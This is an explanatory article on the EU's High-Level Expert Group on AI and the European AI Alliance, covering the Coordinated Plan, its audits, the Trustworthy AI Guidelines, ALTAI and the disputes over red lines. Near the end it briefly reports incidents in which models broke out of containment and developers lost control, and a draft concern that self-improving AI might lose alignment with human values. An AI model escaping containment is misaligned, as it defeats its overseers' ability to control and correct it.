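# Predecessors of the European AI Office: the High-Level Expert Group and the European AI Alliance

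## How the Commission organised its AI policy from 2018

The European Commission sought outside advice on artificial intelligence through two bodies, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and the European AI Alliance, which both began on 14 June 2018. The expert group had 52 members and lasted two years. The AI Alliance was an online forum that anybody could join, and it ran until 2025. Both were part of a wider programme that also included an investment plan agreed with the member states and, from 2020, a proposal to legislate. That programme led to the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, which has been in force since 1 August 2024. The European AI Office, a department of the Commission created in 2024, helps to apply the Act and supervises general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different tasks.

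The Commission is the EU's executive. It manages the EU budget and proposes laws, which the European Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the member states) then amend and adopt. Its staff work in departments called directorates-general. One of these, DG CONNECT, is responsible for digital policy. It ran both the expert group and the AI Alliance, and now includes the AI Office.

Most of what the Commission issued on AI between 2018 and 2020 had no legal force. A Communication sets out what the Commission intends to do and would like others to do. It can announce spending or a future legislative proposal, but it does not oblige any company or government to act. A White Paper is closer to legislation because it proposes options for a law and invites comment, though the Commission may still drop the idea. An expert group only advises, and the Commission chooses its members, writes its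 mandate and can disregard its advice.

### The strategy and the Coordinated Plan

In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Smuha (2019), the lawyer who coordinated the expert group at DG CONNECT, traces the policy to an invitation from the European Council, the summit of EU heads of state and government, to put forward a European approach to AI. The Commission responded on 25 April 2018 with the Communication "Artificial Intelligence for Europe". It aimed to increase investment in AI and its use across the economy, prepare for social and economic changes such as the loss of jobs to automation, and ensure an appropriate ethical and legal framework. The Commission defined AI as systems that analyse their environment and act, with some autonomy, to achieve specific goals, which covered spam filters as well as robots.

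Two weeks earlier, on 10 April, member states had begun signing a declaration of cooperation on AI at Digital Day, an event in Brussels. Signing was voluntary, and signatories expressed a willingness to work together more closely. The declaration had 28 signatories by June, and by December every member state and Norway had signed. The strategy built on the declaration by proposing a joint plan, to be ready by the end of the year.

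That plan appeared on 7 December 2018 as the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a short Communication with a long annex of actions. The Commission had drafted it between June and November with the Member States' Group on Digitising European Industry and AI, a committee of national officials, joined by Norway and Switzerland. In its *Questions and Answers* (2018) on the plan, the Commission named four areas of joint action:

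- **Investment.** The Commission would prepare a research partnership with industry and mobilise an initial €100 million in 2020 for start-ups in AI and blockchain. It also proposed up to €1.5 billion for large sites where firms could test AI in real conditions.
- **Data.** Common "data spaces" would pool data from sectors such as manufacturing and energy for training AI. A shared database of medical images, given voluntarily by patients, would start with the most common cancers.
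- **Talent.** Governments would exchange ideas on training and keeping specialists, and the Commission would support master's degrees and doctorates in AI.
- **Trust.** The expert group would write ethics guidelines, while the Commission checked whether existing safety and liability law could cope with AI.

Smuha puts the number of actions at around 70. The European Court of Auditors' *EU:s ambitioner i fråga om artificiell intelligens* (2024), the Swedish edition of a later audit, counts 60, of which 43 fell to the Commission and 17 to the member states. The plan was not binding. The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the annex containing the actions, encouraged every government to have a national AI strategy by mid-2019 but let each decide its form and content. The committee of national officials was to meet at least twice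 a year, and the signatories were to review the plan annually.

The plan set two investment targets, both combining private money with national and European public money. The first was to invest at least €20 billion in total from 2018 to 2020, and the second was to raise investment over the following decade until it reached €20 billion a year. Public money would make up €7 billion of the yearly target. The Commission committed €1.5 billion from its research programme for 2018–2020, 70% more than in 2014–2017, and proposed at least €1 billion a year after that. Its contribution would therefore be about 7.5% of the first target and 5% of the second, with the rest depending on decisions by governments and companies.

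Later documents described the second target differently. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gave it as at least €20 billion "annually over the next decade", and the auditors also read it as €20 billion in each of ten years. That would total €200 billion, considerably more than the gradual increase described in 2018 would.

In April 2021, alongside its proposal for the AI Act, the Commission published a revised plan. In its formal reply to the auditors, the European Commission (2024) later explained that the plan was meant to accelerate investment, get national strategies carried out and align national policies with European ones. In the revised plan, the Commission announced €7 billion of EU money for 2021–2027 and chose seven priority sectors: environment, health, robotics, the public sector, home affairs, mobility and agriculture.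 It did not change the €20 billion targets.

### What the plan delivered

Investment in the EU rose steadily from 2018 to 2020 and seems to have exceeded the first target. The European Court of Auditors reached this conclusion using estimates by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. *AI Watch* (Evas, Sipinen and colleagues, 2022) estimates investment in 2020 at €12.7–16 billion, after growth of 20–28% that year and 43–51% the year before. Working backwards from those rates gives roughly €30–37 billion for the three years.

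The estimate, however, includes spending on skills, data, product design and organisation that accompanies AI, and the 2018 plan never specified what should count. An earlier report in the European Commission's *AI Watch* series put 2019 investment at only €7.9–9 billion, well below what the later growth rates imply for that year. The first target was probably met under either method, but the auditors found no documented reasoning behind the targets and no method for measuring them. That target was also a poor measure of progress towards the plan's stated ambition of global leadership, because Europe could meet it while the investment gap with the United States widened. Over the same three years, that gap more than doubled, to over €10 billion.

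Newer figures make the yearly target harder to interpret. *Measuring AI investment*, an analysis on the OECD's AI policy website, puts total AI investment in the EU in 2023 at €257 billion, of which €188 billion was private and €69 billion public. That is almost thirteen times the target. The baseline estimate apparently includes the pay of ICT specialists and academic teachers, since the analysis has to leave both out for earlier years because data are lacking. The figure does not show that investment grew sixteenfold from the €16 billion of 2020. The same line of work also produced the OECD's *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which sets out a method for estimating public and private spending on AI assets and capabilities.

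The audit was severe on the individual projects. The Commission had committed €110.8 million to four test facilities, compared with the €1.5 billion planned for test sites. The fund for AI and blockchain start-ups had paid out about €394 million by the end of 2022, around 30% of the total expected over ten years, including private co-investment. The auditors sampled 20 companies it had funded and found that 60% showed no cutting-edge AI innovation and around half were based outside the EU. The Commission replied that such infrastructure takes years to build and that the test facilities were fully operational by March 2024.

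The auditors and the European Commission also disagreed over the EU's own contribution. The auditors accepted that research funding had grown in line with the goal in 2018–2020. For 2021–2022 they found a shortfall of €600 million because the new research programme started late, Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024) reported. The Commission countered that it had mobilised more than €3 billion in calls for proposals in those two years, well above €1 billion a year. It based this figure on a more detailed way of tagging AI within research projects, so part of the dispute may again be about what counts as AI.

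The Coordinated Plan's record is weakest on coordination. Ten member states had published a national strategy by the June 2019 deadline, and five of those had done so before the plan existed. Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece and Romania still had none in mid-2023. The Commission regards the 23 strategies adopted by then as proof that the plan worked, and most governments that had no AI policy in 2018 did acquire one. Yet only nine of the 20 national authorities that answered the auditors' survey had multi-year targets for public spending on AI, and the Commission never worked out what each country should contribute to the €20 billion. The promised annual reviews did not take place. In 2022 the Commission wrote one internal report, which covered some of its own actions and none of the member states'. Its monitoring service, *AI Watch*, closed the same year.

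In November 2024, ministers in the Council of the European Union agreed that the 2018 targets "can no longer serve as a benchmark" and asked for a new plan with better-founded targets (*Council Conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 08/2024*, 2024). They also warned that prescriptive national targets might distort investment, which leaves open how any new European total would be reached. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review carried out under an agreement with DG CONNECT, drew on surveys of and interviews with national policymakers. It found that nearly all member states now had a strategy, but fewer than half had a dedicated budget for it, and most included AI spending in wider digital programmes, where it was hard to isolate.

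### The expert group

The plan's work on trust went differently because it depended far less on other people's budgets. The Commission opened a call for experts on 9 March 2018, more than six weeks before it published the strategy they were to support, and closed it on 9 April. It received nearly 500 applications, according to its *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). On 14 June it appointed 52 people from universities, business and civil society, a mix that later drew criticism. They first met on 27 June.

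The Commission's register of expert groups, reproduced in EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), lists the group as "informal" and "temporary", with DG CONNECT in charge. It still had a broad mandate to propose ethics guidelines, recommend medium- and long-term policy, and help the Commission reach a wider public. Its tasks also included helping to prepare legislative proposals, so it was formally linked to future law from the start, although it had no power to draft legislation.

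In practice, the expert group's work consisted of two documents. The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, published on 8 April 2019, were written for the people and organisations that develop, deploy or use AI. The 33 Policy and Investment Recommendations followed in June 2019 and were written for the EU institutions and national governments. Smuha describes the two as complementary, with the guidelines covering what practitioners should do beyond their legal obligations and the recommendations covering what public authorities should fund and how they should regulate.

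The group's mandate was due to end with the June 2019 presentation, but the European Commission then extended it by a year so that the group could try out the Guidelines with organisations that build or use AI. The group finished in July 2020 with two further documents: a self-assessment questionnaire based on the Guidelines and a paper applying the Recommendations to the public sector, healthcare and manufacturing.

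### From the AI Alliance to the Apply AI Alliance

The Commission created the AI Alliance to involve more people than the 52 who could sit on the expert group. Anyone interested in AI could apply by creating an EU login and filling in a form. Once the Commission had validated the form, they could post documents, write blogs and take part in discussions. Membership was more than 2,700 in April 2019, passed 3,500 that summer and later exceeded 4,000.

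Accounts of which body guided the other have changed over time. Under the 2018 mandate, the experts were to steer the Alliance, collect its members' views and reflect them in their reports. *The European AI Alliance*, a European Commission web page from the forum's later years, instead describes the forum as created "to steer the work of" the expert group. The mandate is the better evidence because both bodies worked under it.

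Members could reach the experts by writing on the forum, commenting on drafts, or attending an assembly. The first assembly, in June 2019, brought 500 members together with the Commission and the expert group. The second took place online in October 2020, with more than 1,900 participants. By then the expert group no longer existed, and the subject was the White Paper. Further assemblies took place in September 2021, with the Slovenian presidency of the Council, and in November 2023, in Madrid.

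Alliance members had limited influence through these routes. The experts decided how much weight to give each comment, and the Commission then decided how much weight to give the experts' advice. Non-members could also comment on the draft Guidelines. The Commission credits the Alliance with contributing to some of its most important AI initiatives, but its evidence consists largely of attendance figures and numbers of contributions, which don't show whether participants changed anything. The Alliance's clearest use was probably as a source of objections and practical detail that the 52 experts would not have thought of.

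In October 2025 the Commission replaced the European AI Alliance with the Apply AI Alliance, named after a new strategy for speeding up the use of AI in sectors such as healthcare, manufacturing, energy and public administration. The new Alliance keeps the open forum, and anyone may still join. *The Apply AI Alliance*, a notice on the EU's open data portal, data.europa.eu, presents it as continuing the older Alliance's work with a wider focus on putting policy into practice.

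The Commission now consults participants for a different purpose than in 2018, when it wanted help with ethics guidelines and recommendations for future policy. According to the Commission, its departments now hold yearly workshops for each sector on what hinders companies from adopting AI, such as high costs or a lack of compatible data and expert knowledge. The AI Office uses the results to prepare possible measures, which it presents at an annual gathering. The change is only partial, since the first Alliance also aimed to promote AI. With the AI Act in force, the Commission also had less need for advice on whether Europe should have such a law.

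Access has also changed. Organisations must now join a "Stakeholders' Catalogue", from which the Commission chooses whom to invite to the workshops. The catalogue is open only to organisations with headquarters in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) or Switzerland. Everyone else can read and post on the forum.

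## What "trustworthy AI" meant, and how it was to be checked

Governments and private bodies were producing many sets of ethical principles for AI while the expert group worked. Denmark, Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Singapore and Dubai all had their own projects. Smuha recalls that the group did not want to add another list that companies could endorse for publicity without changing anything. The 52 experts therefore wrote the Guidelines in layers, beginning with a definition and ending with questions that a development team could answer about its own product.

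### From a definition to a list of questions

The experts defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. Lawful AI complies with all applicable law. Ethical AI respects ethical principles and values even where the law has gaps or is out of date. Robust AI is sound both technically and in the setting where people use it, because a system built with good intentions can still do harm. A system needs all three, but cep's *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, a policy brief from a German think tank, notes that the Guidelines give advice only on ethics and robustness. The experts assumed compliance with the law, so an organisation could satisfy every item in the Guidelines without establishing that its system met the full definition of trustworthy AI.

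The ethical component rests on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Explicability covers both making a system understandable and making clear who is accountable for it. The experts derived the principles from the rights in the EU treaties and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. According to Smuha, starting from these rights gave people of very different backgrounds some common ground and made the result more likely to be accepted outside Europe.

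The *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence released for comment in December 2018, includes an example of deriving principles and values from rights. Human dignity means that every person has value, regardless of looks, job or country. People should therefore be free to make choices about their own lives, which is the principle of autonomy. To make such choices about an AI system, they need enough information, so autonomy requires informed consent. Each step is plausible but none is a strict deduction, and the group conceded that values often come before rights and principles.

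Seven requirements turn the principles into properties that an organisation can build into a system or its operation. The table follows the summary in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) and matches each requirement with the draft requirements on the same topics.

| Final requirement | What it demands | Matching draft requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions and step in when necessary | Human autonomy; governance of AI autonomy |
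| Technical robustness and safety | The system resists attack, gives accurate and reproducible results, and has a fallback plan | Robustness; safety |
| Privacy and data governance | The organisation protects personal data, controls access and checks data quality | Privacy; data governance |
| Transparency | The organisation can trace and explain decisions, and people know that they are dealing with AI | Transparency |
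| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to disabled people, and those affected have a say | Design for all; non-discrimination |
| Societal and environmental well-being | The organisation considers effects on society, other living beings and future generations | None |
| Accountability | Auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can obtain redress | Accountability |

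Some of the draft's advice was specific. The experts advised developers to make sure that pictures of the same person did not appear in both the training data and the test data, because that would invalidate the test. On accountability, they observed that money may make up for a system wrongly refusing to reimburse a medicine, but a victim of discrimination may care at least as much about an explanation and an apology.

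The principle of human autonomy, for example, leads to the requirement of human oversight. The principle is that people who interact with AI must keep "full and effective self-determination over themselves". Oversight can take three forms. If a bank uses AI to screen loan applications, a human in the loop is an employee who can intervene in every decision. With a human on the loop, employees intervene in the design and monitor the system as it runs, but do not review each application. A human in command watches the system's wider effects and can decide to stop using it. Systems that leave people less room to intervene need more testing and stricter governance.

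In the last layer, this becomes a set of questions. The draft list included whether the organisation had provided for human control at each stage, whether a self-learning system had a "stop button", and who was responsible for verifying that people could govern the system. In the final list of 2020, a team states which form of oversight it uses, whether the people concerned have had training, how it would detect and respond to harmful effects, whether anyone can safely abort an operation, and what extra controls apply if the system goes on learning. The bank cannot answer these questions by declaring its respect for autonomy, but it could report that an employee reviews every refusal even if that employee has thirty seconds per case and always agrees with the machine. A separate question covers over-reliance on AI, but the bank would answer that one itself too.

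### What the consultation changed

The draft was open for comment for six weeks and drew more than 500 responses. National officials added their comments at a meeting in January 2019. Smuha's account helps to separate the changes made in response to comments from those that came out of the group's own arguments.

The group's clearest response to comments on the draft was to add a third component. The draft had only two, technical robustness and an "ethical purpose" that combined fundamental rights, applicable regulation and ethical principles. Numerous commenters objected that this combination blurred the difference between obeying the law and behaving ethically, and at worst suggested that voluntary ethics could replace legislation. The group set up a small legal task force to go through the text, and made "lawful" a separate component.

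Commenters also wanted to know what to do when principles conflict. In one short paragraph of the draft, the group had written that there was "no set way" to deal with trade-offs and advised organisations to involve ethics experts. The final text covers the question at greater length and includes the example of predictive policing, which may reduce crime but involves surveillance that restricts people's liberty. The group wrote that organisations should reason through such conflicts using evidence and document their decisions. Some rights, such as human dignity, cannot be balanced against other interests, and where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, development and use "should not proceed in that form". This rule is firmer than the draft's advice, although each organisation still judges for itself what is acceptable. *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy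 AI* (2019), a post on the legal blog Inside Privacy, compares the two versions and identifies two subjects on which the final text goes further, existing law and competing requirements.

A smaller change was to the draft's slogan, "Trustworthy AI made in Europe". Commenters found it too narrow because a system built elsewhere can affect Europeans just as much, so the group widened the aim to cover all AI applications in Europe.

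The final guidelines dropped beneficence, the duty to do good, from the draft's five principles. The draft had taken these from AI4People, a project that had added explicability to four well-known principles of medical ethics. Smuha names beneficence among the most controversial points inside the group and does not connect its removal to the consultation. Opinions on it did not divide neatly between industry, academics and civil society. Part of its content survived, because sustainability and social opportunity, which the draft had covered under beneficence, fit under the new requirement on societal and environmental well-being. But a duty to do good might have counted as a reason to build a system, while a company can meet a duty to avoid harm by not building one.

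The group reduced the ten requirements to seven mostly by merging pairs, as the table shows, and Smuha does not attribute this change to the comments either. By the time it finished in March 2019, the group had also dropped the idea of red lines and shortened a passage on long-term risks. It adopted the text by consensus, and no member wrote a dissenting opinion, although every member could have. The group noted on the first page that members did not necessarily agree with every statement.

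### Whether a machine can be trustworthy

Some critics rejected the term itself, arguing that trust belongs to relations between people, so it makes no sense to call a machine trustworthy. Philosophers often describe this as the difference between trust and reliance. A driver relies on a car's brakes, but if they fail, the brakes have not betrayed the driver, though a garage that skipped the inspection may have.

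The group responded in the final Guidelines by extending trustworthiness beyond the AI system to "all actors and processes" that surround it throughout its life cycle, including the people who develop, deploy and use it.

Philosophers disagree about whether the term "trustworthy AI" is defensible. Mark Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues against the expert group that AI has no emotions and cannot bear responsibility, so people can rely on it but not trust it. Ryan adds that calling AI trustworthy shifts responsibility away from those who make and use it. The group's definition partly meets this objection because it covers those people, but it also covers the machine. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep Trusting!*, defend the term by treating trust in AI and trust between people as distinct notions with a common core. They want to keep the notion of trust in AI because mere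 reliability leaves out the ethical choices involved in designing and using a system.

The group's definition is reasonable. When people ask whether a hospital or an airline is trustworthy, they mean the staff and procedures as well as the equipment. In practice, though, a single company fills in the assessment list, and the more people and processes the term covers, the harder it is for that company to vouch for them all.

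### The pilot and ALTAI

That list was the part of the Guidelines the experts were least ready to release. In the draft, they had promised to adapt it to medical diagnosis and treatment, autonomous driving, insurance premiums, and profiling in law enforcement. Smuha writes that nine months were too short to test it on such cases, so the group published a general list in April 2019 and proposed a public pilot, which the European Commission accepted. Early reactions supported the decision. The Commission reported that stakeholders generally welcomed the practical nature of the Guidelines, while cep found the list helpful but wanted concrete examples.

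The pilot ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019. Organisations that registered received a survey, a smaller number gave in-depth interviews, and anyone could send comments through the AI Alliance. In its White Paper of February 2020, the Commission reported that over 350 organisations had tested the voluntary list. It concluded from their feedback that existing law already reflected several of the requirements but in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight, which gave it an argument for binding rules.

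The revised list of July 2020, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), came as a document and a prototype web tool. It kept the seven requirements but moved the questions about fundamental rights, which had been part of the first requirement, to the front. A team now considers matters such as discrimination and children's rights before it assesses the system in detail. In the web tool, the team answers questions under each requirement, then receives recommendations based on its answers and a chart of how well it judges the system to meet all seven. ALTAI has no pass mark, and nobody outside the organisation has to check the result.

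### A trial on an emergency brake

*Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021) applied ALTAI to SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes a car to avoid hitting a pedestrian. When radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a neural network examines a camera image, and the car brakes if the network recognises a pedestrian. A separate safety mechanism rejects images that differ too much from the network's training data and hands control back to the driver. The researchers imagined a supplier that sells SMIRK to a carmaker in increasingly advanced versions, the last of which retrains itself in the car every night. Two students drafted the assessment, two researchers refined it with particular attention to ethics, and four engineers from industry validated it.

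SMIRK brakes without the driver's approval, so it has a human on the loop, and nobody can abort its instant decisions. In answering the questions on oversight, Borg and colleagues concluded that training for the developers who monitor the system was crucial. They also noticed that the most advanced version could not learn equally well from both kinds of mistake. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the driver's own braking can reveal the error, but if it brakes for nothing, the driver has to report it, so the car needs a button or voice control for reporting.

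Most of ALTAI applied to the prototype, but several groups of questions did not. The researchers set aside those about emotional attachment to the system and about telling users that they are dealing with AI, because a driver interacts with the car and not with one of its many subsystems. They left accessibility to the carmaker for the same reason. They excluded redress because the driver remains responsible. They judged the entire requirement on society and the environment irrelevant because driver assistance affects them only marginally and indirectly.

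That last exclusion is hard to accept as a general rule. Almost any component maker could claim it, and if the carmaker also treats the wider effects as someone else's responsibility, no one assesses them. The Guidelines define trustworthiness across the whole chain of people and processes, but ALTAI does not divide the assessment among the companies in that chain. Borg and colleagues asked for more guidance for developers in complicated supply chains.

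ALTAI requires users to state which definition of fairness they apply, but suggests none. Company X defined fairness as the absence of unwanted bias that systematically favours privileged groups. A competitor could choose a weaker definition and give an equally complete answer.

The study ends with three recommendations:

- **Stages.** ALTAI should have versions for the conceptual, development and operational phases, because many of its questions read as if the product were already complete.
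- **Sectors.** Task forces of ethicists and engineers should adapt it to fields such as medicine, finance and cars, starting with examples. This is close to what the expert group had promised in December 2018.
- **Structure.** Its authors should split the overloaded requirement on robustness and safety, and remove questions on accountability that repeat earlier ones.

Company X is fictional, and the researchers assessed a system from their own project. Their study is therefore better evidence of whether the questions fit than of whether answering them makes a product safer. ALTAI seems to have added little on technical safety, since the researchers expected certification under the car industry's standards to satisfy its requirements in that area. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023), whose review of ALTAI was not limited to one application, also saw a gap between its high-level principles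 and the practical support developers need.

Better questions would not change companies' incentives. A company that wants to look responsible has a reason to score itself generously, and a careless one has little reason to use ALTAI. The experts had warned in their draft that trustworthy AI was not a matter of "ticking boxes", but they had no power to stop companies from treating it that way. The digital rights organisation Access Now, which had a member in the expert group, wanted the principles to become enforceable law. Its *Algorithmic accountability* argues that a company can perhaps write off the breach of an ethical principle as collateral damage, whereas human rights must be respected in all circumstances.

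### The Guidelines in the AI Act

The AI Act turned some of the requirements, including human oversight, into legal duties for high-risk AI, but it did not make the Guidelines themselves binding. They appear mainly in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but create no obligations themselves. Recital 27 lists the seven requirements as "non-binding ethical principles" and encourages companies, researchers, civil society and standards bodies to take them into account in voluntary best practices and standards. It also makes them a basis for codes of conduct under the Act. Recital 165 encourages providers and deployers of all AI systems, high-risk or not, to apply additional requirements voluntarily, such as elements of the Guidelines.

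Under Article 95, the AI Office and the member states are to help draw up such codes. The codes are to have clear objectives and indicators that measure whether signatories achieve them. ALTAI never had a common measure of that kind. A well-designed code could provide one and make companies' results comparable, though joining would still be voluntary.

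## Red lines, long-term risks and the charge of ethics washing

In the debate over the Guidelines, a red line meant a use of AI that society should rule out whatever its benefits. Ethics washing means using ethical debate or voluntary principles to delay or replace binding rules. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and one of the expert group's 52 members, made the charge of ethics washing in an op-ed as soon as the Guidelines appeared. In the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls the Guidelines a compromise "of which I am not proud" but also the best in the world on the subject.

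The charge combines three claims: that industry dominated the group, that industry representatives removed the red lines, and that the result served to delay legislation. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others, and one can accept some without accepting the rest.

### Who sat in the group

Klöver and Fanta's article *No red lines*, which the research organisation AlgorithmWatch published in English, counts 23 of the 52 experts as coming from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Including lobby associations brings the number to 26, half the group. The article identifies only four experts in ethics.

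The Commission gave its own figures in reply to a question from the European Parliament. *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (Breton, 2022) puts the group's final membership, after replacements, at 50. Of these, 23 came from industry, 17 from academia and 10 from civil society and public bodies, though only six of those ten represented civil society. A third count, in EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), has 26 business representatives among 56 members, a total that probably includes replacements.

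Business therefore held between 44% and 50% of the seats, depending on the count. It was the largest bloc, with almost four members for each one from civil society in the final group, but "dominated" is too strong if it means that companies could outvote everyone else. Some companies were also connected to the group in more than one way. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, pointed out to Klöver and Fanta that the software company SAP had an employee in the group, belonged to the lobby association DigitalEurope, which also had a seat, and had the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, on its supervisory board. The European Trade Union Confederation got a seat only when one of its member unions gave up a place, according to EUobserver.

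The European Commission first planned a smaller group. Its *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* provided for up to 30 members, and internal documents that EUobserver obtained included plans for more civil society experts and fewer corporate ones. Breton defended the final mix, saying that the group also had to advise on investment and policy, which required companies of different sizes and sectors. That explains why there were many companies, but not why there were so few consumer and civil rights groups.

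A separate dispute concerned the academics' ties to industry. Under the call, only people appointed in a personal capacity had to declare their interests, since company representatives were openly there for their companies. The Commission says it scrutinised these declarations, but it refused EUobserver access to them because they contained personal data. The outlet then used public information to show that at least nine academics and civil society representatives worked for institutions with funding ties to large technology companies.

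Two of its examples were Luciano Floridi, whose Oxford laboratory had received money from Google and Microsoft, and Andrea Renda, who held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe. Both denied any conflict of interest. Floridi said funders had no influence on the research or the advice, and Renda said Google had played no part in the appointment. Mohamed Abdalla, a researcher at the University of Toronto, told EUobserver that funding can matter without changing anyone's opinion, because academics who are critical of the industry are less likely to apply for its money. Access Now, which campaigned for red lines within the group, also took money from technology companies. Funding therefore does not reliably show how a particular member argued, but because the declarations were unpublished, outsiders had little other information to judge by.

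### How the red lines disappeared

The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to draw up the red lines. After several workshops they had a list that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring of the kind practised in China, automated facial identification, and AI systems that conceal that they are AI.

According to Metzinger, Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, then gave instructions to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. Metzinger told EUobserver that industry representatives had issued an ultimatum: "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving." Pachl gave Klöver and Fanta a similar account, saying that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope, had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to them and did not respond to EUobserver, though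 it quotes the DigitalEurope head calling the group "very diverse".

By the time the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence released a public draft in December 2018, the proposed red lines had become examples of "critical concerns", as *The Rules Governing AI Are Being Shaped by Tech Firms* (2021) reported. Microsoft, which had no seat of its own in the group but belonged to DigitalEurope, appeared pleased with the new wording. A red line would have ruled out a use of AI entirely, whereas the draft said that "a balance must thus be considered" between what AI can do and what it should do. The group applied this even to weapons that choose their own targets, which it said could also reduce collateral damage. Those who commented on the draft never had the original version to compare it with.

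Smuha, the group's coordinator, describes its work differently. The members had to reach consensus, so no set of stakeholders could impose its views on the others. Nobody used the right to dissent. On the most controversial points, opinions often did not divide along stakeholder lines. The text was not binding, as critics complained, because the Commission had asked for a non-binding one.

The last point is right, but while consensus stops a group of members from forcing something into a text, it also lets them keep something out, as Metzinger says happened. A credible threat to walk out would have been enough, with or without a majority. Smuha's examples of disagreements that cut across stakeholder groups are general AI and the duty to do good, not the red lines. The absence of dissenting opinions also proves little, since Metzinger evidently preferred a disappointing text to none.

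Two members from different backgrounds agree that industry got the red lines removed, and Smuha's reply does little to counter that claim. But both members were on the losing side, and companies did not win every argument. When Google's representative proposed copying part of the company's ethics guidelines into the group's text, other members refused. Metzinger's complaint that the final document contained no non-negotiable principles is also overstated. The group wrote that some rights, such as human dignity, allow no trade-offs, but it no longer named any use of AI that those rights rule out.

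### The dispute over long-term risks

The draft also had a subsection on "potential longer-term concerns", which the group marked as highly controversial among its members. It gave three examples: machines with subjective experience, machines that make their own moral judgements and act on them, and artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision. General intelligence here means the ability to learn any intellectual task a human can.

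A footnote explained the third example. Such a system could build a more powerful successor, which could do the same again. Even if the first designers had carefully given it human values, nothing would guarantee that those values survived each redesign, so it "might lose alignment with human values". The group accepted that the probability might be very low, but argued that the harm could be so great that people should devote resources to reducing the uncertainty.

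Public comments were as divided as the experts. Smuha recalls that the members argued about general AI and artificial moral agents until the last hour of their last meeting. Metzinger and the mathematician Olle Häggström had worked on additional text, but none of it got into the Guidelines, as Häggström (2019) wrote the day after publication. Klöver and Fanta report that Floridi and another member, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum, had threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. Their article includes no response from Floridi or Dignum.

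The final Guidelines still have a short paragraph under the same heading, although Klöver and Fanta reported that the section had "disappeared completely" except for a hint in a footnote. The paragraph repeats that current AI is limited to particular domains, says that one can hypothesise critical long-term concerns, and calls for regular assessment because their impact could be high. The examples moved to a footnote, which lists general AI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, superintelligence and transformative AI, and adds that many people consider them unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta quote this footnote in slightly different words, probably because it had been translated into German and back. The final Guidelines omit the explanation of how a self-improving system might lose its values, which was the only passage that told readers what the danger was.

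Those who thought the passage unrealistic had a reasonable case in 2019. All AI then in use was specialised and depended on engineers to specify its goals, as the draft acknowledged. Researchers disagreed about whether anyone could build general AI, and they had no accepted theory of consciousness to help them recognise a conscious machine. The argument that improbable events deserve attention if they would cause great harm requires some estimate of their probability, and the group conceded that no scientific method could provide one for the rarest events. The Guidelines were also meant for practitioners, and a bank that screens loan applications can do nothing about superintelligence. According to Smuha, most members accepted that long-term risks deserved assessment but disagreed about whether these scenarios were among them.

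Later events have undermined that scepticism about loss of control. The draft placed self-improving general AI in "the very distant future", but on 9 October 2026 the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific advisers on recursive self-improvement and on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. In those incidents, models broke out of containment, but none had redesigned itself and lost its values in the process. The incidents support the general worry more than the specific mechanism in the footnote, and they provide no evidence either way about artificial consciousness.

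### What became of each contested item

The table follows the five disputed subjects from the draft to the rules that now apply. These rules include the AI Act and the voluntary July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which providers can sign to show that they meet their duties under the Act.

| Subject | Draft, December 2018 | Guidelines, April 2019 | AI Act or 2025 code |
|---|---|---|---|
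| Citizen scoring | Large-scale moral scoring by public authorities endangers freedom; narrower scoring should be transparent, ideally with an opt-out | Scoring needs a clear justification and must be proportionate and fair | Ban on social scoring that leads to disproportionate treatment, or to harmful treatment in an unrelated context |
| Biometric identification | Strong concern unless existing law or core values clearly warrant it | Same concern, with a call to define if, when and how to allow it | Ban on live identification by police in public places, with exceptions; most other remote identification is high-risk |
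| Covert AI | People must always know whether they are dealing with a machine | Same principle | Duty to tell people, unless it is obvious |
| Autonomous weapons | Support for the European Parliament's call for a legally binding common position | Same support | No rule, because the Act excludes purely military AI |
| Loss of control | Self-improving AI might lose alignment with human values | General mention of long-term concerns; general AI named in a footnote | Duty to assess and reduce systemic risks; loss of control named in the code |

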